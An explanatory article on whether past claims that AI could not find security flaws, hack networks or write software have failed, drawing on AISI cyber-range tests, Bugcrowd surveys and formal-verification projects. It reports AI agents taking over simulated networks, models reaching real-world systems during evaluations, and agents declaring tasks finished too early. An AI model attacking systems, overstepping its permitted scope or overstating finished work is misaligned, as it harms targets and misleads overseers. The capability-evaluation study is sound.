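# Past claims that AI could not do security and programming work: how accurate they proved

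## What it means to say AI cannot do a task, and when such a claim has failed

Specialists in computer security and programming have often said that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot write working software, find flaws in other people's software, or break into networks. A ceiling claim is a statement that AI cannot do a given task, whether now, before some stated date, or ever. Companies decide what to defend against, and governments decide what to test for, partly on the basis of such claims. Some ceiling claims failed within months, and others still stand. Some predictions that AI would soon master a task were also premature. Judging whether a claim has failed requires attention to its wording, because people who argue about this often disagree about what was claimed.

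A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a claim that AI cannot do a task has failed. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This result did not clearly contradict the claim, which was about reliable execution by the systems of February. Most people would not call three in ten reliable, and the developer, Anthropic, did not announce the model until April. However, a reader could easily have concluded from the claim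 that a complete attack lay some way off, which Bengio and colleagues had not written and which proved wrong.

### The vocabulary

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. It answers a question and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command through a tool such as a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), reading the result and choosing the next command. How well an agent performs depends on its elicitation, which includes the tools, instructions, number of attempts and computing budget that testers give it. Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

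A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw. Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, and a system may be able to do one but not the other. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. Machines have been finding zero-days for decades through fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program random inputs until something breaks. Few people called that AI, but anyone who says that "machines cannot find security flaws" has to explain why fuzzing does not count.

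Most of the evidence comes from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In a capture-the-flag contest, players attack deliberately weak systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text called "flags". A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can try out a whole attack. The ranges that AISI used in the first half of 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A bug bounty is money a company pays to outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its products. Unlike contestants, who know that somebody has planted a solution, bounty hunters don't know whether there is anything to find.

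### Three forms of the claim

The claim "present systems cannot find zero-days" covers only the systems that existed when it was made. One genuine success by any of those systems refutes it, even if the success comes later, when someone gives better tools to an old model that had failed before. A newer model's success makes the claim out of date but, strictly speaking, does not refute it.

Claims that AI cannot do a task are harder to confirm than they look, because the tester may be at fault when a system fails. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They separate competence from performance with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that skill even when bad lighting causes him to make mistakes.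 Poor elicitation can hide a language model's capability in the same way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar line between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. To say that present systems cannot do a task is to claim that the capability is absent, but a failed test often shows only that the model did not succeed with the elicitation used. A single failed item is even weaker evidence, because the model may have erred by chance, the wording may have been ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread the answer. For these reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats such a failure as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

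Successes can also be misleading. Kevin may have memorised the labels of the vases on the table. Harding and Sharadin also describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model did not add the numbers. Similarly, a model can answer benchmark questions correctly because they were in its training data. Anyone who says that a system has refuted a claim about what AI cannot do therefore needs some reason to think that it did the task, and not something else that looked like it. In security this is often easy to show, because an exploit either works or does not, and no model can have memorised a flaw that nobody had yet found.

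A claim with a date, such as "not before 2030", is the easiest to judge. A success before the date refutes it. If the date passes without one, the claim was right, provided that somebody seriously tried. But people often leave the date out. After April 2026, AISI built several harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected this test to hold "for a lot longer" than it did. If the range had lasted two years, one could have argued about whether that expectation had failed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that two OpenAI models had solved it by 1 December, less than eight months after AISI built it, so the expectation failed on any reading.

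A claim that AI will never do a task covers every system that anyone will build. A single success at any time refutes it, and no number of failures can confirm it, because a later system might succeed. Only a mathematical proof could confirm it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, and related theorems rule out a tool that finds every flaw in every program without false alarms. But these theorems only rule out getting every case right, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw. Outside mathematics, people who say "never" can point only to the failures of present systems, so their claim depends almost entirely on a further argument that no later system could have what present ones lack.

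### What a testable claim has to fix

AI developers often justify releasing a model by saying that it cannot do serious harm, so the wording of such claims matters to them in practice. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the system is not capable of the harmful act even without any safeguards. The claims at the top of such an argument, such as that a system gives no help to attackers, tend to be vague and impossible to prove directly. The template breaks them down into narrower claims, ending with something like "the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on this set of tasks". This approach assumes that the list of dangers is complete and that the test tasks resemble the real ones. If either assumption is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when every score is accurate.

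A claim that AI cannot do a task is testable only if it specifies the task, the system and its tools, the amount of human help, the success rate, the cost and the date. If any of these is missing, people can later dispute whether the claim has failed.

A claim that AI cannot do a task needs to specify how hard the task is. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% in picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level capture-the-flag contest, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one. There would have been evidence for saying either that AI is good at capture-the-flag or that it is hopeless at it.

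Whether AI can do a task depends just as much on which system is meant. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes found Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the most recent leading models at developing exploits and at attacking a simulated network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Even naming the model may not be specific enough. When AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's success rate on the 32-step attack rose from three in ten to six in ten, with no new product release in between.

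Human help also raises the question of who is doing the task. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do X" from "a user can do X with the model", and the second can be true when the first is false. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. This could count as refuting or confirming an earlier claim that AI could not hack a company, depending on what the claim allowed humans to do.

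People who say AI cannot do a task most easily forget to specify the token budget. AISI tested seven models on two ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off and no special skill needed from the operator. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated what the models could do. The date of the claim also matters. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

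*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, contains a good example of a specified claim. The claim is about a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, working alone with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection. This implies that, with the same budget, the model should be expected to succeed less than 80% of the time on longer tasks. AISI keeps the budget low so that results stay comparable over the years. When it lifted the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon for them.

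By contrast, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems in actual use, and build working exploits for them, without human help. This criterion specifies the task, the targets and the amount of human help, but not a success rate or a price. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI thereby withdrew a ceiling claim without claiming that Astra had the ability.

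The claim "AI can't really hack" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that in December 2026, no publicly available AI agent, using ordinary security tools and no human help after the first instruction, can succeed in more than half of its attempts to take over a company network monitored by a security team, for under $1,000 of computing per attempt. Other people could choose different figures, as long as they choose them before they see the result.

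Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This does not disprove the rewritten claim, which specifies public access and a security team, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and no security team was watching. A set-up error also gave the model a head start. Without those two conditions, the claim would be hard to defend. The original sentence had only the word "really" to imply them, and that word was vague enough to cover any other conditions its author might have thought of afterwards.

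### Three grades of overturning

A claim that AI cannot do a task has failed once an AI system has done the task under the conditions stated in the claim. People who announce that such a claim has failed often don't say whether the system has done the task once, does it reliably, or does it routinely in real work.

The difference between doing a task once and doing it reliably is one of probability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by *p*, the chance that a system succeeds in a single attempt on a given computing budget. If *p* is below a tiny bound ε, success is practically impossible. If *p* is at or above a threshold δ, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, it succeeds occasionally. The bound ε is meant to account for luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of printing any text, including a working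 exploit, but nobody would say that it can hack. "Done once" should therefore mean a success that such luck does not explain.

The success rate δ required to call a system reliable is a choice. AISI uses 0.8 for its time horizons, and by that standard three successes in ten attempts are not reliable. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of failure. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 97% for *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed therefore benefits almost as much as they would from a reliable tool, while a programmer whose changes go live at the first attempt would break something seven times in ten. High success rates in small samples also call for some caution, because twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 78%.

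Published results often mix the two grades. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges "at least once", which is evidence of what is possible. It also gives an average success rate of 59% on another set, which is evidence of how reliably the model succeeds. The model solved nothing on the company's hardest tier, "Elite", so a claim that it could not do those challenges held at every grade.

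Only evidence from practice, not a test score, can establish that AI is used routinely in real work. AI is now used this way in the search for vulnerabilities. In a speech in November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand such patches in one month. Horne credited AI for the speed, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The patch counts alone do not show how many of the flaws AI found, but they make it hard to maintain that AI plays no part in the everyday work.

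The claim that AI agents cannot break into real organisations' systems on their own can be read in three ways. If it means that this has never happened, it failed in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If it means that agents cannot do so reliably, the question is open, because the twelve-out-of-twelve result comes from a simulation with no defenders. If it means that agents do not do so routinely, it still stood in the autumn, though less securely. At the start of November, officials had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly found flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks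 later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, all of them through familiar weaknesses. Those attacks involved people using agents, not agents acting alone. By then, the related claim that criminals do not routinely use such agents had become very hard to defend.

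## The argument that programming needs human understanding

People argued that computers could not write software long before language models existed. The argument has kept much the same shape for forty years:

1. Programming consists mainly of understanding a problem and designing a solution to it. Writing the code is the smaller part.
2. Machines cannot understand problems or design solutions.
3. No method in sight would enable them to.
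4. So the main part of programming will stay with people.

The argument relies on the claim that no method is in sight to move from a description of present machines to a forecast. This premise is the hardest to support, because a new method can arrive quickly and experts on the old methods may not expect it.

### Two forecasts from the 1980s

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for it. Some people hoped that automatic programming would help, with a person stating what a program should do and a computer writing it. Parnas replied that if the person describes the steps of the solution, that is already a program, and if the person describes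 only the desired result, the computer will usually produce something hopelessly inefficient. Since the 1940s the phrase "automatic programming" had always meant a more convenient programming language, and Parnas expected no substantial change.

Parnas was no more hopeful about the AI of the time, much of which consisted of rules of thumb that researchers had collected from human experts. The rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and nobody could tell when a program built from them would fail. This was a fair criticism of rule-based systems, but he did not consider programs that learn from large numbers of examples.

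The essays contain one dated forecast, and it covers only missile-defence software. Parnas wrote that he could not build this software even with unlimited resources, and that twenty more years of research would not change this. One of his main reasons was that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. That obstacle remains whether a person or a machine writes the code, so later progress in AI programming is not evidence against the forecast.

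A year later, Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. He distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out a complex set of interlocking concepts, from the accidental difficulty of expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a particular machine. Eliminating all the accidental work would make programming ten times faster only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and Brooks doubted that it still did.

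Brooks thought AI would not help much because the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He acknowledged that automatic programming already worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and there are many known methods of solution and rules for choosing among them. Ordinary software lacks these properties, and Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how anyone could extend the technique to it.

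Brooks's prediction covered the ten years to 1996. *The mythical silver bullet* (2026) recounts that he reviewed it in 1995 and concluded that it had been correct, so this ceiling claim held until its date. The reasoning behind it was weaker. Parnas and Brooks went through the methods of their day one by one and judged most of them accurately, but then concluded that no other method would work. Training very large models on existing text and code eventually worked, and Brooks's failure to imagine a method in 1986 was poor evidence about what would exist in 2026.

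### Putting a probability on the argument

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. It gave 4.2% for developers of application software, 13% for developers of systems software and 48% for computer programmers. Information security analysts, web developers and network architects shared a single figure of 21%. In the American classification, programmers mainly turn other people's specifications into code, while developers design the software. The gap between the figures for programmers and developers therefore matches Brooks's distinction between deciding what to say and saying it.

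To get these numbers, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then took nine scores for every occupation from O\*NET, an American database of what jobs require. The scores measured three things they expected computers to lack for another decade or two: skill in perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labelled occupations to estimate how the labels depended on the scores. For each of the 702 occupations, the model then calculated a number *f* and converted it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so that *f* = 0 gives 50%. Engineering and science jobs had low probabilities largely because they require creativity.

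Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means the labels followed consistently from the nine scores, but it is no evidence that the labels were right about the future. The model started from the premise that machines lack creativity, and its probabilities reflected that premise.

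Frey and Osborne made a quite different forecast in the prose of the same paper. They wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", because large databases of code could allow algorithms to learn to write programs from a person's specification. This is close to what happened. The nine scores could not reflect this because they measure what a job demands of people, not how much recorded work a machine could learn from.

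The probabilities have not been proved wrong, since they concern the full automation of an occupation over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and companies still employ software developers. The assumption about creativity has proved less accurate. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to creative machines was stating what people value precisely enough for a program to use it, but for a good deal of software, a set of automatic tests does this.

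### One programmer's statements, 2024 to 2026

Salvatore Sanfilippo created Redis, a widely used database that keeps its data in memory. His blog shows how his view of AI's limits changed as he judged the same kind of work.

In January 2024 Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, found that GPT-4 could write short Python scripts that worked the first time. In system programming, meaning low-level software such as databases, it almost always failed when a task required complex reasoning. He tested it on a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tells whether an item is probably in a set. A good Bloom filter turns each item into several unrelated numbers, but GPT-4 wrote only two fixed functions to do this, and they were too crude. When Sanfilippo asked separately for a function that could produce any quantity of such numbers, the result was much better, though GPT-4 had not used such a function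 when writing the whole filter.

Sanfilippo's *Human coders are still better than LLMs* (May 2025) describes work on a real bug in Redis. The program stores certain data as a network of items in which every link should run in both directions. If a damaged file contains a one-way link, Redis may later try to read memory it has already released. A simple check for one-way links fixed the bug but raised the loading time for 20 million items from 45 seconds to about 90. Sanfilippo asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, for a faster solution. It suggested sorting the links to speed up each search, but offered nothing better.

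Sanfilippo then thought of combining all the links into one running value with XOR, an operation in which a number entered twice cancels itself out. Every two-way link appears twice, so a nonzero result means some link runs only one way. Gemini replied that several one-way links might cancel each other out. Sanfilippo asked it for a remedy, got nothing useful, and devised one himself by scrambling each link with a secret random value before combining it. He concluded that people still had a creative advantage, and that unconventional solutions like this were "extremely hard for LLMs".

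This was weak evidence for a general limit. It came from one problem and one model, used in a chat rather than as an agent working on the Redis code. Sanfilippo had not yet decided whether to use the scheme, and he acknowledged that talking to the model might have led him to it.

By January 2026 he had changed his mind about how soon AI would transform programming. Sanfilippo's *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (2026) describes four tasks that took hours instead of weeks, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, doing much of the work:

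- It added support for international text to a library for editing command lines, and built a simulated terminal for testing it.
- It tracked down intermittent failures in the Redis tests by reproducing them, inspecting the running programs and fixing the bugs.
- It wrote a 700-line C library for running a small language model in five minutes. The library gave the same output as PyTorch, the standard software, and was 15% slower.
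- It repeated Sanfilippo's recent changes to part of Redis in about 20 minutes, working from his design document.

None of this strictly contradicts the post of May 2025. The model did not have to find an unexpected trick in any of the four tasks, and a person had already done the design for the last one. But Sanfilippo clearly reversed his view of system programming, which he had singled out in 2024 as the area where models failed and now called "particularly apt" for them. He also admitted he had been wrong to expect at least a few more years before AI completely reshaped programming. Both the models and the way he used them had changed. An agent that can run a program, see it fail and try again has a considerable advantage over a chatbot that answers once.

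In July 2026 Sanfilippo went further, arguing in *Control the ideas, not the code* that programmers who read all the code AI writes for them are often wasting their time. He wrote that nobody can review 5,000 lines a day, and that models write good individual functions but are weaker, though improving, on large ideas. He therefore advised programmers to question the agent about its design and test the result thoroughly. He still read every AI-written change to Redis, out of respect for users who edit the files by hand, but thought this mostly pointless. He expected the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models to find far more errors in his latest changes than he would.

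Sanfilippo still left it to people to decide what the software is for, choose the design, think of new features and judge quality. His example was DwarfStar, a program for running language models on one's own computer. AI wrote all of the code that made two particular models run on it, but someone had to understand how such models work and what speed was achievable, rather than just ask for a working version. He was unsure whether beginners could gain that understanding without writing code, and advised them to build a small database or interpreter themselves.

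These are one programmer's reports about his own work, and he did not measure how long it would have taken without AI. They do show how easily a statement about AI's present limits becomes outdated. He described the human contribution as sound low-level code in 2024, the clever trick in 2025, and the overall design by the middle of 2026. Each description may have been accurate when he wrote it but would have been a poor guide to the following two years.

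### Work too laborious to attempt

Some programming was impractical because it took too much careful labour. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. A small program called a proof checker then confirms every step. The proofs that Parnas had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines, and Brooks wrote a year later that the technique did not promise to save labour. People later verified larger programs, but only with great effort. The proof of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

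When Claude Code was new, a verification expert wrote in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that its skill at machine-checked proofs was "very surprising", though it still needed a human project manager. In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. Kleppmann's reason was that a model's fabrications do little harm in this work, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

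Ten months later Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published results that confirmed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents security proofs that Claude wrote for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A program converted the existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size could make the tests fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that during the work Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

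Claude's new proofs show that 239 test programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. This is a more modest result than the seL4 team's proof that their system does what its specification requires, so Claude has not done the work of seL4 123 times over. But Brooks's objection was about labour, and on that point the result is hard to dispute, because no team of people would have written 180 million lines of proof for these libraries.

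A week later two security companies, Zellic and V12, announced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model and far more common. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) credited leading AI models combined with expert human guidance. The claim that such proofs are too laborious for AI has therefore failed for large projects led by specialists, but not yet for an ordinary programmer working alone.

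### Cheaply checkable tasks

In February 2026 a group of Claude agents wrote a C compiler almost entirely on their own. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run, and writing one is a traditional test of programming skill. Critics objected that Claude's compiler covered the easier parts of the job and produced very slow programs. Still, a few years earlier hardly anyone would have expected AI to get that far.

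Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has offered an explanation of why AI managed such large projects but did some small ones badly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) separates tasks whose results a computer can test quickly and automatically from the rest. On these easily tested tasks, an agent can write tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. It may make many foolish mistakes, but the tests expose them. Developers can also train a model on millions of such tasks, because a computer can mark the answers.

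Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code was of low quality and the agents tended to declare themselves finished too early. Greenblatt, a specialist who followed the field closely, also admitted that he had underestimated AI on checkable tasks. He had expected it to handle checkable tasks about four times as long as those in a standard collection of test tasks, but the true factor appeared to be around twenty.

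Whether a program can check the work explains much of the order in which the claims failed. Claude Code could compare its C library with PyTorch and rerun the Redis tests until they passed. A compiler can be tested on existing programs, and a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof. No program can test whether Redis ought to have a particular feature, and Sanfilippo still makes such decisions himself.

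If a computer can easily check the results of a task, AI will probably master that task before others of similar difficulty, but this is little help in predicting the year. A computer can quickly test a Bloom filter by filling it and counting the errors, yet GPT-4 wrote its answer in a single reply, without running such a test, and did the job badly. Proof checkers had also existed for decades before the 123-library project.

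Hindsight may also have influenced Greenblatt, who described the pattern after several of these successes. Kleppmann's forecast is better evidence, since it used the same reasoning and came before the result. Successes are also much easier to demonstrate on tasks that take little effort to check. If an AI system had excellent judgment about which products to build, it might take years to show this, and in the meantime people would go on saying that it lacked such judgment.

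A rival explanation is that these projects are easy to divide. Someone who knows little about how a whole compiler works can pick one failing test, make it pass and confirm that nothing else has broken. Enough people doing this could finish the project without any of them understanding all of it. One of Greenblatt's own trials suggests this is at least partly right. He asked agents to improve a piece of AI research software that experts had already optimised heavily. A computer could easily check the results, but no easy small steps were left, and the agents made only about a week's worth of progress because they lacked good ideas. Easy checking seems to help most when many small improvements can add up to a solution.

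Defenders of the original argument wrongly assumed that a machine would have to understand a large program to write one. For some programs, a great many attempts and a reliable test substituted for that understanding.

### Whether Brooks was right about deciding what to build

Defenders of Brooks can reply that all of this concerns the part he called accidental. He wrote that the hardest single part of building software is "deciding precisely what to build", and that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Verification specialists now say much the same. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts by having a model formalise some code. They welcome the result but say it does not settle whether the code is correct, because someone has to decide what "correct" means.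 As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, specifications become the bottleneck. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has brought verification into the mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

The 123-library project fits this reply well. It could cover so many libraries because it required almost no decisions about the specification. Nobody wants a library to crash, and the existing tests already showed where to look. Specifying what each library should do would have required 123 separate sets of decisions.

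Sanfilippo's experience only partly fits this argument. When Claude Code repeated his Redis changes in 20 minutes, it started from a finished design, so the essential work in Brooks's sense was already complete. By Brooks's arithmetic, going from weeks to hours means well over nine-tenths of the remaining effort was accidental. But the agent had no design document when fixing the intermittent test failures, and had to work out the cause itself. Brooks counted specifying, designing and testing the concepts as essential work, and AI has taken over a good deal of the testing and some of the design.

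The reply is therefore strongest as a claim about the present. Greenblatt found that AI's poor judgment was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate research projects, and that its judgment was improving more slowly than its other abilities. This supports the view that people still need to make the main decisions in software projects in 2026, but not that they always will. Brooks's essay contains no argument that a machine could never learn to make those decisions.

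Brooks also suggested how code that takes less effort to write might help with the essential part. He thought clients could not specify a modern program correctly before they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. When a prototype takes weeks, people can try very few. Sanfilippo had long wanted his simulated terminal but could never justify the effort for a side project, and he found out what it was like only once an agent could build it from a description.

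## The argument that finding security flaws needs human creativity

Security specialists argue that finding a flaw takes creativity because a hacker has to notice something the software's developer overlooked. They say a machine cannot do that, however fast it is or however long it runs. In 2016, a machine competed for the first time in DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament, one of the hardest hacking contests in the world, and finished last.

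### A machine at DEF CON

DARPA, a research agency of the American defence department, set up the Cyber Grand Challenge to develop computers that could find and repair flaws without human help. In the qualifying round in June 2015, the systems of 28 teams had 24 hours to examine 131 programs and found flaws in more than 99 of them, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) by LegitBS, the group that ran the human tournament.

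DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records that seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and played 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes. The organisers gave them previously unanalysed programs containing hidden flaws. Each system had to find the flaws, patch its own copies and attack its opponents' copies. The systems used fuzzing and other automatic ways of analysing programs, and none was a language model. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won.

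DEF CON's organisers then invited Mayhem to play against 14 human teams. Mike Walker, who managed the challenge, said in DARPA's announcement of the winners (2016), "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem did finish last, with 72,047 points. The team above it scored 73,368 and the winning team 113,555.

The small gap to the next team is hard to interpret. LegitBS wrote that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. But teams also earned points for keeping programs working and making them run efficiently, so the scores do not isolate skill at finding flaws. The organisers had also switched the tournament to the format of the machine contest, with simplified programs that could not open files. On ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, Mayhem's developers attributed the result to technical problems, the inflexibility of machines and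 a harder contest. The machine final had about 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while the human contest had perhaps a dozen.

The people involved drew modest conclusions. Walker thought automation might "someday" give defenders a fair fight, and LegitBS was confident that tools from the challenge would become a regular part of such contests. Walker's forecast of a limit on what AI could do proved correct, but he applied it only to one machine in one weekend's game.

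### What hackers told Bugcrowd

In *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023* (2023), Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, surveyed 1,000 hackers who use its platform. When asked whether generative AI would "eventually replicate the human creativity of hackers", 72% said no. Yet 55% thought that AI already outperformed hackers (21%) or would do so within five years (34%).

If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% of them held both views, because 55% and 72% add up to 127%. The views are compatible, since AI could outperform people, for example by finding a larger number of serious flaws, without being creative. But anyone who expects this to happen has accepted that most of the work does not require creativity.

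A bounty hunter known as Nerdwell gave the reasoning in an interview for the same report, saying that AI is good at recognising patterns and at "applying well-known solutions to well-known problems", whereas people look for novelty. That difference would protect human hackers only if finding flaws were mostly a search for novelty, and Bugcrowd did not ask whether it is.

The survey also shows how wording affects such figures. In 2020, 78% of hackers told Bugcrowd that they would keep outperforming AI for the next ten years. In 2023, the company asked whether AI outperforms hackers, in the present tense, and interpreted a plain "no" as "never". A hacker who expected AI to catch up in eight years had no suitable answer. The 2023 report nevertheless calls this "the same question" as in 2020 and treats the difference in results as a fall in confidence.

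For the 2024 edition, Bugcrowd surveyed 1,300 hackers. BetaNews' *Over 80 percent of hackers believe the AI threat landscape is moving* reports that 22% believed AI outperforms human hackers and 30% believed it can replicate human creativity. Help Net Security's *Hackers are finding new ways to leverage AI* describes this as consistent with 2023, and the numbers are close. But the creativity question, at least as these outlets reported it, was about what AI can do now, while the 2023 question was about what it will eventually do. Someone could reasonably believe that AI will eventually replicate human creativity but can't yet.

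The headline of Bugcrowd's October 2024 press release reported that the share of hackers who think AI increases the value of hacking rose from 21% to 71% in a year. The 21% is probably a printing error. In the 2023 report, the chart on AI's value has the same three figures as the chart on whether AI outperforms hackers, so someone seems to have copied them from one chart to the other. Bugcrowd's *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023), the press release from that year, put the share at 64%, which means the rise was probably about seven percentage points rather than fifty.

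By January 2026 the emphasis had moved to how hackers use AI. Digital IT News' *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*, which summarizes that year's edition, reports that 82% of more than 2,000 participants used AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. The summary gives no figure on creativity. Bugcrowd's *Three years of AI innovation and hacking* reports that more experienced hackers were slightly more likely to have adopted AI. Bugcrowd's chief executive now spoke of "human-augmented intelligence".

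These surveys are good evidence of what working hackers believed, but not of what AI could do. The respondents earned money from finding flaws and Bugcrowd sells their services, so both had a financial interest in the answer. The claim made by the 72% is also harder to judge than a count of real flaws, and almost impossible to refute, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has replicated human creativity.

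### From one flaw to hundreds

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Google's researchers had developed the agent from an earlier system, Project Naptime. They showed it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the programmers had not fixed. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release.

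Google's team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they described their results as highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective. This was a sensible reading of a single success, and it left open whether AI added anything to defenders' existing tools. But the success refuted any claim that language models could not find a real zero-day.

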